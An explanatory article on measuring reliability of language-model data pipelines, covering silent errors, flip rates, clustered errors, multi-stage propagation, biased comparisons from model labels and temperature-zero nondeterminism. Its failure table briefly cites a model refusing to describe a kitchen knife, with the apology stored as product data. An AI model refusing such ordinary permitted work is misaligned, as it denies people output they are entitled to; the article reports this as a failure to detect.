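# Reliability failures of language models in large data-processing pipelines, and how to measure them

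## What these pipelines do and what counts as a failure

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Most people know these models as chat assistants, but companies also use them as a step in data processing. A language-model pipeline is a program that passes many records through one or more model steps and stores the results for other systems to use. Retailers use pipelines to fill in product attributes, financial firms use them to extract figures from company filings, and advertisers use them to write copy. Each record is called an item, and each pass over a set of items is called a run.

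Most of the outputs are right, but the wrong ones tend to look just like the right ones, and with thousands or millions of items nobody reads more than a few. This makes it hard to tell how reliable a pipeline is. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. The definition has to come first, and it is easiest to work out on a single item.

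### One listing, one night

Amazon researchers Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete description of such a system in *Scaling E-Commerce Attribute Extraction with Parallel Decoding*. They extracted attributes for hundreds of millions of products across two marketplaces, and they plan to process new products daily or weekly and the full catalogue every month. Suppose a seller uploads a listing for an espresso machine in the afternoon and a job like theirs processes it that night.

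The input is the listing's title, bullet points and description, which mention a 67-ounce tank and a 15-bar pump in the seller's own words. The program also loads a schema, a fixed list of the fields an output must have, with each field's data type and sometimes its permitted values. For coffee makers, the Amazon schema includes a brew type (one of five options), a pump pressure in bars and a tank capacity in ounces. Every coffee maker gets the same fields so that shoppers can compare them.

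Next, the program pastes the listing and the field names into a prompt template. *Breaking the Autoregressive Chain* (Glavas, Vedula and colleagues, 2026) includes a real template, with instructions to extract every attribute, keep values to five words or fewer, and write "null" wherever the product information does not explicitly give a value. The model must answer in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values that other programs can read. The program sends the same instructions for every item, including the espresso machine.

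The program then calls the model. Amazon uses Qwen3-4B, a small, cheap model that the team trained on answers from the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. For the sample machine in the paper, it returns "Semi-Automatic", "15 bars", "67 oz" and so on. The program parses the JSON and checks the data types. If either step fails, the item goes back in the queue for the next job. Output that passes both steps is schema-valid, meaning that it has the required fields and types, though the values may be false.

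Finally, the program writes the values to a database for other software to use. Vedula and colleagues list product comparison, search and recommendation among the uses. *From Unstructured to Structured (2026)* describes a similar system at a large online retailer, which uses the extracted attributes to rank products and to help train another model that finds similar ones, then applies rules about pricing and availability in a later layer. When a shopper filters for tanks above 60 ounces, whether the espresso machine appears depends on a short string that no person has looked at.

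Pipelines in other industries have the same kind of problem. A finance pipeline stores "4,812" from the revenue row of a filing but misses the words "in thousands" at the top of the column. The stored revenue is a thousandth of the real figure, but it passes the type check because it is a valid number. A marketing pipeline writes the headline "Free returns, always" for a shop that charges for returns, and the headline runs because it fits the character limit.

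In a chat, a person reads each answer and can object to it or rephrase the question. In a pipeline, the answers go instead to software that accepts any value that fits the field, and the prompt stays fixed, so a flaw in its wording can affect every item of a certain kind. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) draws the same contrast between chats, where invented content is at least visible, and deployed systems, where it passes from module to module with no error signal.

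Some of these problems are older than language models. Coucke, Sodt and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Data Processing with Minimal Toil*, describe how scheduled jobs at Google could alter a whole dataset at once, and how corrupt output from one job spread to the jobs and services that depended on it. They also separate freshness (whether the job finished in time) from correctness (whether it produced the right results), and a job can consistently finish on time while producing wrong results.

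### The types of failure

An error is loud if it triggers an exception, a failed check or an alert, and silent if it triggers nothing. Dependability engineers have long made this distinction. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, includes it in a vocabulary of faults, errors and failures for computer systems in general. Six types of failure cover most of what goes wrong in language-model pipelines.

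| Failure | Example | Loud or silent? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing item | The request for the espresso machine expires and no record comes back | Loud if the program compares items sent with items received, otherwise silent |
| Malformed output | The answer reaches its length limit and breaks off halfway through a field | Loud: parsing fails |
| Refusal stored as data | The model declines to describe a kitchen knife, and its apology lands in the description field | Silent unless the program checks for refusals |
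| Schema-valid wrong value | "76 oz" for a 67-ounce tank | Silent |
| Invented value | "15 bars" for a listing with no mention of pressure | Silent |
| Different answer on a repeat run | "Thermocoil" on Monday and "Thermoblock" on Tuesday, from the same text | Silent unless the program compares runs |

Several of these failures can be loud or silent depending on a few lines of code. For example, OpenAI's *Batch API*, a service for large jobs that can wait up to a day, writes failed and expired requests to a separate error file. A program that reads only the main output file will silently drop those items. The results may also come back in a different order from the requests, so OpenAI tells developers to match them by ID. A program that matches them by line number instead can assign the espresso machine's attributes to a toaster without causing any parsing errors.

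Similarly, a refused request still returns status code 200, the ordinary web code for success, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide. A separate field marks the refusal, and the text may not match the schema. If the program ignores this marker and writes the text to a free-text field, it saves the refusal message in the database as a product description.

The two most worrying rows are the wrong value and the invented value, because no format check can catch them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer a mode that forces the model's answer to fit a schema. This removes nearly all malformed output, but OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide says that the results "can still contain mistakes" and that forcing a schema onto unrelated input can lead the model to make values up. For example, if a seller lists a packet of paper filters under coffee makers, the model might well invent a pump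 pressure for it. Small format errors can also get through. Anthropic warns that a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization and no error, so the model may return "Steam wand" where a search filter expects "Steam Wand".

In the Amazon system, enforcing a strict format did little to improve accuracy. When Vedula and colleagues restricted values to valid types and permitted options, the constraint affected fewer than 1% of the extracted values. Yet about 15% of the outputs fell short of a "correct" grade, so most of the shortfall was not due to invalid types or options.

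### Error rate, variance and systematic error

The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong. Counting errors requires ground truth, the correct answers for a set of items, which usually comes from people who have read the inputs. Collecting it is expensive. Glavas and colleagues had a human-annotated set of 1,943 Amazon products but no labels for a larger collection, so they trained a smaller model on GPT-4.1's answers and graded the results with an LLM judge, a language model that grades language model outputs. Their judge sorts each value into one of five classes: correct, incorrect, missing (the text has a value but the model returned null), correct null (the text has none and the model returned null), and hallucination (the text has none but the model supplied one).

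A judge's verdict can be wrong. In the later Amazon study, the judge and human annotators agreed on 91% of values. If the error rate is about 15%, disagreement on the other 9% leaves a lot of doubt about which outputs are wrong.

The headline number also depends on the denominator. The judge graded 85% of outputs correct, but 33 of those percentage points were correct nulls, meaning fields left empty because the text had no value for them. These are fair to count as successes, but a search filter mostly uses the filled fields. Among those, excluding format violations and cases the judge could not decide, about 11% were incorrect or had no clear support in the listing. The Amazon team found that about half of the unsupported values were reasonable inferences, such as "plastic" from "BPA-free". Counting those as correct lowers the figure to about 7%. The same run therefore has an error rate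 of 15%, 11% or 7%, depending on what counts as a failure and which outputs are in the denominator.

Run-to-run variance, unlike the error rate, describes how much the outputs change when the pipeline processes the same items again. A simple measure is the flip rate, the share of items whose final decision differs between two runs. Measuring the flip rate requires no ground truth, so it is tempting to use it in place of the error rate.

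A systematic error recurs in the same direction on similar items, so rerunning the pipeline and averaging the results does not remove it. In the made-up example below, two pipelines extract the tank capacity of ten coffee makers in ounces. Three listings give the capacity in cups, which are 5 ounces for these machines. Pipeline A always assumes a cup is 8 ounces, while Pipeline B makes scattered mistakes. Wrong values are in bold.

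| Item | Listing text | True value | A, every run | B, run 1 | B, run 2 | B, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 oz tank | 67 | 67 | **76** | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | brews 12 cups | 60 | **96** | 60 | **12** | 60 |
| 3 | 60 oz reservoir | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | **66** |
| 4 | makes 10 cups | 50 | **80** | 50 | 50 | **40** |
| 5 | 40 oz tank, 12 oz milk jug | 40 | 40 | **52** | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 48 oz tank | 48 | 48 | 48 | **84** | 48 |
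| 7 | brews 8 cups | 40 | **64** | 40 | 40 | **48** |
| 8 | 75 oz tank | 75 | 75 | **57** | 75 | 75 |
| 9 | 34 oz tank | 34 | 34 | 34 | **43** | 34 |
| 10 | 56 oz tank | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |

Both pipelines get three items in ten wrong on every run, so their error rates are identical. Pipeline A has a flip rate of zero, and it will overstate every capacity given in cups by 60% until somebody changes it. Pipeline B flips on six items in ten between any two runs, but taking the majority answer from its three runs gets all ten items right. The same vote doesn't change A's answers. B's errors also nearly cancel in the average. The true mean is 53 ounces, and the means of B's runs are between 52.7 and 53.4, while A's mean is 62.

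Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They propose a separate score for outcome consistency. For each task *t*, let *p* be the share of repeated runs that succeed. The score is the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when every task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when every task succeeds half the time. Pipeline A scores 1. Pipeline B has nine items with *p* = 2/3, which contribute 1/9 each, and one item with *p* = 1, so it scores 0.2. By design, the score measures consistency separately from accuracy, so a pipeline does not score higher for being right.

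A flip rate still gives some information about errors. If an item has exactly one right answer and two runs disagree on it, at least one run is wrong. The average error rate of the two runs is therefore at least half the flip rate. For B, six flips in ten imply an error rate of at least 30%, which happens to equal its actual error rate. For A, the bound is zero, which is uninformative because runs can agree on a wrong answer.

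Real systems do make this kind of repeated mistake. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent when a model's preferred answer is wrong and 15 further random samples all have the same meaning. The paper tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. These older models were answering from memory rather than reading a product listing, so the proportions may not carry over to a pipeline.

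The Amazon figures do hint at something similar, though. Across five runs on 50 products, about 93% of outputs were the same or equivalent in meaning. The judge classed roughly 12% of outputs in a different, larger sample as errors, so even if the 7% that varied were all errors, they would explain only part of that rate. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that a good share of the errors recurred unchanged in every run.

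### Three meanings of "batch"

People who work on pipelines use "batch" to mean three unrelated things, and those who mix them up look for faults in the wrong place.

The oldest meaning of "batch" is a scheduled job. Coucke and colleagues define a batch job as one that does a finite amount of work, typically by scanning stored data, and then stops. The retailer's nightly run is an example. OpenAI's Batch API also fits this meaning. A developer uploads a file of up to 50,000 requests, and the service processes them within 24 hours. Each request keeps its own prompt, so the espresso machine and the toaster appear together only if the developer puts both in one request.

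In server batching, the model provider groups unrelated requests, often from different customers, and computes them together to use its hardware efficiently. The user doesn't see or control the grouping. Because the grouping doesn't change the text of the prompt, it can affect the answer only through differences in the model's arithmetic.

A multi-item prompt asks for one answer for each of several items in a single request. The model reads the items together, so one item's details can end up in another's record, or an item can be missing from the answer. Glavas and colleagues put six products in each prompt and note that earlier researchers called this "batch prompting".

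A pipeline can use all three kinds of batch at once. The Amazon job runs on a schedule, puts six products in each prompt, and runs several prompts together on each processor. Amazon runs its own model, so it can set how many prompts run together. A company that buys its model calls from a provider usually can't, and an engineer there who hears that "the batch changed the answer" should first find out which kind of batch is meant.

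## How errors add up over many inputs

If a pipeline processes one million items with an error rate of 0.5%, the expected number of errors is 1,000,000 × 0.005 = 5,000. The exact count will vary between sets of items. If errors are independent, its standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) is √(*Np*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is the number of items and *p* is the error rate. Here that is √(1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 70, so 95% of the time there would be roughly 4,860 to 5,140 errors. A manager could plan for 5,000 corrections and rarely be off by more than 3%.

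The error rate also depends on what counts as an item. Suppose each listing has 20 fields, and the model gets each field right 99.5% of the time. The chance that a listing has no errors is then 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, so roughly 95,000 of the million listings contain at least one wrong value. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives a smaller example in which ten elements, each right 90% of the time, are all right only 35% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but the paper warns that language models violate that assumption. Once a model misreads a constraint, everything that depends on that constraint tends to go wrong together.

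With this bunching, the million listings still have about 100,000 wrong fields on average, but fewer listings contain them. The spread around that average can change a lot.

### Listings that share a template

Sellers rarely write every listing from scratch. One seller may upload 1,000 coffee makers with the same layout, and if the model misreads that layout, it can get hundreds of them wrong at once. Statisticians handle this with the design effect, which Kish proposed in 1965 for surveys that interview many people in the same neighbourhood. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, applies it to text classification:

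design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of items in each cluster, and *r* is the within-cluster correlation. Items in a cluster go wrong independently if *r* is 0, and are all right or all wrong together if *r* is 1. The design effect multiplies the variance, so its square root multiplies the standard deviation.

With clusters of 1,000 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, which raises the standard deviation about tenfold, from 70 to 710. The 95% range becomes roughly 3,600 to 6,400 errors. The million items give an estimate of the error rate only as precise as about 9,900 independent items would.

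A correlation of 0.1 would arise, for example, if about 48 of the 1,000 templates had an error rate of just over 10% and the other 952 had no errors. The overall rate would still be 0.5%. The number of errors would vary between catalogues because some contain more bad templates than others. It would vary much less if the pipeline processed the same catalogue twice, since the bad templates would be the same.

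The formula is an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own error rate.

Researchers have measured this sort of clustering in language models, though with much smaller clusters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors (the standard deviations of estimated scores) for Anthropic models with and without accounting for related questions. Accounting for them made the standard error 3.05 times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage, 1.88 times as large on maths questions that each appeared in several languages, and 1.10 times as large on another reading test. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name particular people, found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 outputs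 gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

None of these figures comes from product templates, so the correlation of 0.1 above is a guess. But with clusters this large, even a correlation of 0.01 would more than triple the standard deviation.

In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that the failures within any one deployment fall into a few recurring types. If so, a single fix could remove hundreds of errors. Their evidence is suggestive at best. They cite a finding that two error types made up 86% of failures on a coding benchmark, but one of the two is "AssertionError", which Python reports when a test fails for any reason. They also assume, rather than measure, that a deployment has a limited number of failure types.

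### Several stages in a row

Many pipelines have more than one model step. The first might sort a listing into a category, the second extract its attributes, the third convert the units and the fourth write a description. If each step handles 99% of items correctly and the errors are independent, 96.1% of items (0.99⁴) pass through all four steps without an error, and about 39,000 in a million do not. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses the same formula to show that only 36.6% of items would pass through 100 such steps without an error.

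Multiplying the stages' accuracy rates gives the wrong answer if their errors are correlated. With four stages that are each 99% accurate, as many as 99% of items can survive if every stage fails on the same difficult listings, but only 96% survive if each stage fails on different ones. Multiplication, which assumes independent errors, gives a result close to that worst case. Using a different model at each stage doesn't guarantee independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often.

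Later stages can also correct or omit earlier errors. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong figures after the first stage of a four-stage pipeline that turns company filings into financial reports. With no checks between stages, 60.7% of the wrong figures remained at the end. Later stages had corrected or omitted most of the rest.

Singh and Pawar then added an automatic check after each of the first three stages. The checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the planted figures. Multiplying those rates gives an expected survival rate of 10.6%, but 16.2% survived. They attribute the gap to rounding and reformatting, but the checks also caught many of the same figures. The first caught 75.4%, and all three together caught only 76.9%.

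Information can also be lost between stages, because a stage can do exactly what its prompt asks and still leave out something the next stage needs. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared maths pipelines in which each later stage saw only the previous stage's output with pipelines in which it also saw the original problem. In the worst case, a four-stage pipeline using Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of problems when later stages couldn't see the original problem and 55.5% when they could. In a three-stage version, the loss fell from 36.5 percentage points to 7.0 when the prompt told a stage to pass on the relationships between the numbers as well as the numbers themselves.

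These were open models with up to 24 billion parameters, and maths problems are unusually sensitive to a missing detail, so a product pipeline may well lose less. Still, testing each stage in isolation can miss this kind of loss. For example, the finance pipeline that stored "4,812" without "in thousands" would pass a test that checks only the digits. Structured hand-offs seem to help. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that they improved accuracy, while pipelines without clear roles and checks did worse than a single competent model.

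### Rare categories

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to categories that hardly ever occur. Suppose 1 in 1,000 listings is for a banned product. The model has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of banned listings, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it passes 99% of permitted ones. In a million listings, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
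| Permitted | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, or about 9%. The model is still 99% accurate overall, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. Counting flags would overestimate how common banned products are by a factor of 11.

Perfect sensitivity would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, because the false flags come from the very large pool of permitted listings. But a specificity of 99.9% would make nearly half of the flags correct. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which covers language-model labelling of rare violations, therefore bases its validation sample sizes on the items that don't break the rules. Many such items are needed to estimate a small false-positive rate precisely.

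Mistakes in the reference labels can also make a model look less accurate than it is. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a 7-billion-parameter model to flag remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings and compared the flags with a field that employers fill in. By that measure, in the tenth of the data where remote jobs were rarest, the model wrongly flagged only 0.3% of the non-remote jobs, but 10 of its 26 flags were wrong. An audit of the whole dataset found that 86% of the apparently false flags were for jobs that were remote according to their own text.

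### Totals that depend on a few large values

A low error rate can hide a large error in a total, because the rate counts every error equally, whatever its size. Suppose a pipeline extracts the revenue of 10,000 companies that average $1 million each, for a total of $10 billion. If the model misreads a single $1 million figure as $1 billion, the error rate is only 0.01%, but the total rises by about 10%. A random check of 500 companies would have only a 5% chance of including the bad figure. Checking the median revenue is also unlikely to reveal the problem, because the median would hardly change. Scale errors like this are a known problem in company filings.

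Page views can have a similar effect. A wrong tank capacity matters more on a page seen by a million shoppers than on one seen by ten. If a model does worse on popular listings, the error rate per listing understates how often shoppers see an error. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* makes the same point about violations in widely seen posts and recommends weighting error rates by exposure.

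### When errors bias a comparison

Companies also use model-generated labels to compare groups, for example to find out whether business customers complain more than consumers. A regression can make such comparisons using several explanatory variables at once, such as segment, region and campaign. In these comparisons, a model with many errors may do less harm than one with few.

The reason is a condition that Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, state for the case where the model supplies the outcome. Let *e* be the model's value minus the true value, and let *X* be the explanatory variables. A linear regression is unbiased if E[*e* | *X*] = 0, which means that the average error is zero for every combination of the explanatory variables. (An equal average error in every group would shift the overall level but leave the differences alone.)

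Errors that average out to zero overall can still bias a comparison between groups, as an example in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows. To adapt this to customers, suppose a model scores satisfaction from reviews, and its scores are 0.2 points too high for business customers and 0.2 too low for consumers. With equal numbers of each, the average error is zero, but the model overstates the gap between the groups by 0.4 points. Adding more reviews wouldn't reduce this bias.

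Even random errors also bias comparisons between groups when the labels are yes-or-no. If 20% of one segment and 10% of another complain, and the model flips 15% of labels at random, the measured rates are 29% and 22%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, although the first segment still has the higher rate. If the error rates differ between segments, the measured order can reverse.

Yang and Wang simulated this with 10,000 patients, some of whom received a new drug. Three imaginary labellers read the patients' notes for side effects:

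| Simulated labeller | Accuracy | Estimated effect of the drug (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients and 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients and 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller produced the estimate closest to the true value. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) similarly warns that labelling errors can bias later estimates even when accuracy exceeds 90%.

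Farahat's job postings are a real example in which the model supplied an explanatory variable (whether the job is remote) rather than the outcome (pay). The model missed 55% of remote jobs. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work near the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and the long postings were for better-paid jobs. As a result, remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than comparable jobs, when the corrected figure was about 15%. Checking only the flagged postings would not have revealed the problem, because nearly all of the flags were right. Across 200 resamples of the data, Farahat's 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, never contained the true value.

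A poor category definition can bias estimates even if the model makes no errors. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) found in simulations that an incomplete definition biased estimates even as the model's error rate approached zero. For example, if a prompt leaves out that refund requests count as complaints, a model that follows it perfectly will still undercount complaints.

### How often the conclusion changes

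Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors lead to a wrong conclusion. They ran 37 labelling tasks from published social science on 18 models from the Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o families, with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with each set of model labels, and checked each time whether the difference between the two groups was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

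"LLM hacking" means reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether on purpose or by accident. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%. At least one combination could also hide the difference in 98.1% of the cases where it was real, and reverse it in 68.3%.

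The 94.4% is easy to misread. There were about 90 or more combinations to try for each hypothesis, and 90 independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would give at least one false alarm 99% of the time. The figure therefore mostly shows how easily somebody can find a false effect by searching for one. For an honest analyst who picks one model and one prompt, the accidental error rates are more relevant:

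| Model | Finds a false difference | Misses a real difference | Reverses a real difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Random labels produced false differences only 8% of the time, which suggests that the models' errors were often related to the groups. Baumann and colleagues treat any non-significant result from human labels as a true null, so some of the "false" differences may be real ones that were too small for the human labels to detect. Even so, a rate of 26% is far too high to be explained by chance.

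High accuracy did not guarantee a low risk of wrong conclusions. In one task, a model scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure (the weighted F1 score) and still had a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. The risk also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying ideology.

Yang and Wang compared models that seem equally good. On two question-answering benchmarks, top models with over 60% accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. Yang and Wang then reran two published studies, replacing the human labels with labels from eight models.

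The first study was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, in which human graders had found an effect of 0.44 on essay quality. All eight models also found a positive effect, but their estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human grades did not give the estimate closest to 0.44. The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it links them to bad news. The original study found that it does, but two of the eight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, gave the opposite result.

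### From social science to customer data

The bias condition applies to any labels, whether they describe manifestos, customer segments or campaigns. The percentages are much less likely to apply to other tasks, partly because the models are now old. Many of the social-science tasks also require judgements about ideology or blame, which are harder to agree on than a pump pressure.

Newer models seem better at this kind of work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 14 political science tasks. On the seven tasks where human coders agreed most, their average agreement with each other was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the same coders. The models mostly disagreed with people on texts that people also disagreed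 about. Rewriting one vague set of instructions raised agreement among human coders from about 0.27 to 0.64.

This suggests that unclear instructions now cause much of what looks like model error. But Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement on individual texts, and did not measure whether errors differ between groups. If one customer segment writes more ambiguous messages than another, even a model as good as a careful person could give a biased comparison of the two.

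A business comparison avoids the problem if it uses no model labels, as when a company assigns customers to campaigns at random and counts sales from its own records. The risk is highest when a model labels text that differs between the groups, say in language, length or tone. Random assignment doesn't remove this risk, because a campaign can change what people write, just as the literacy programme was meant to change the pupils' essays.

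Suppose two campaigns each attract 100,000 comments, 10% of which are complaints. The model catches 90% of the complaints in both. But campaign B's jokey advert attracts sarcasm, so the model wrongly flags 3% of B's other comments as complaints, compared with 2% of A's. The measured complaint rates are therefore 10.8% for A and 11.7% for B. The model is at least 96% accurate on both campaigns, but its errors account for the entire difference between them. That difference is more than six times its standard error, so it would pass any ordinary significance test. With 1,000 comments per campaign, the same difference would not be statistically significant.

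Companies usually have far more data than social scientists, so they are more exposed to this kind of false precision. An analyst may also try several prompts until the favoured campaign wins, which is LLM hacking even if it's unintentional. Before trusting a comparison like this one, a company would need human labels from each group separately, because a single overall accuracy figure can't show whether the error rates differ.

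## Experiments that run the same input repeatedly

Two runs over the same items usually give some different outputs, even when the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, is set to zero. Many engineers expect identical outputs at that setting. What a company can do about the differences depends on their causes.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs

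A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. If token *i* has score *yᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is proportional to e^(*yᵢ*/*T*). Lower temperatures shift probability towards the highest-scoring token. At zero the software picks that token without a random draw, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

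Even at temperature zero, a model's results are not fully deterministic, according to Anthropic's *Method* page for the temperature setting. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why, starting with how computers add numbers.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 after each addition and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

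A model's scores come from a huge number of such sums. Kernels, the small programs that do this arithmetic on a graphics chip (GPU), divide the work among the chip's many cores. A large batch of requests provides enough work for every core to compute whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum into pieces, send the pieces to different cores and add up the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so it is effectively random for any one user.

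The differences are tiny and usually don't change which token has the highest score, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the software picked "have". Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so one changed token can change the rest of the text.

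An older explanation for nondeterminism, which Yuan and colleagues repeat, is that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. It also points out that the kernels that generate text rarely add results in order of arrival. If the lab is right, software can remove nondeterminism even on parallel hardware.

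Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City.

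### Kernels that always add in the same order

Thinking Machines Lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Batch-invariant kernels make the model slower. In a test with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved version took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the ordinary kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later version in SGLang, a program for serving models. In 50 trials, one test prompt produced 18 distinct outputs in ordinary mode and one in deterministic mode. LMSYS recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and for work that must be reproducible.

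vLLM's *Batch Invariance* guide describes a similar mode in another serving program. The mode is still in beta, but the developers have verified it on dozens of models, including large ones such as DeepSeek-V3. *LLM-42* (2026) takes a different approach. It generates tokens the fast way, replays them in a fixed order and discards any that don't match, so only the requests that need determinism pay for it.

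All of these methods require control of the server, so a company that buys its model calls from a provider cannot use them. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) notes that hosted services currently do not guarantee determinism.

### Hardware, precision and a hidden date

Like batch size, the type and number of GPUs change the order of additions. Different GPU types use different kernels, and splitting a model across more GPUs splits the sums differently. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. They repeated this at three levels of numerical precision: BF16 and FP16 (16 bits per number) and FP32 (32 bits). BF16 is commonly used but keeps the fewest digits.

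The table shows how much accuracy varied between set-ups on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The first two models are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

| Model | Standard deviation of accuracy, BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Typical variation in answer length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 points | 5.7 | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
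| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 points | 6.0 | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 1.3 | 0 | 119 tokens |

Reasoning models generate more tokens, so near-ties have more chances to occur, and Yuan and colleagues found that these models' top two candidates were often very close. But the 9.2 points look worse than they are, because the test had only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On a 500-problem maths test, the BF16 figures for all four models were between 0.8 and 1.6 points, even though over 90% of the first model's answers diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Most of the divergence therefore had little effect on the overall score.

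FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32 bits. It kept divergence below 3.4%, so flips are rare but still possible. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that LayerCast's arithmetic still differed between GPU types. For the layers that do most of the computation, they wrote kernels that gave identical results on three GPU types and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

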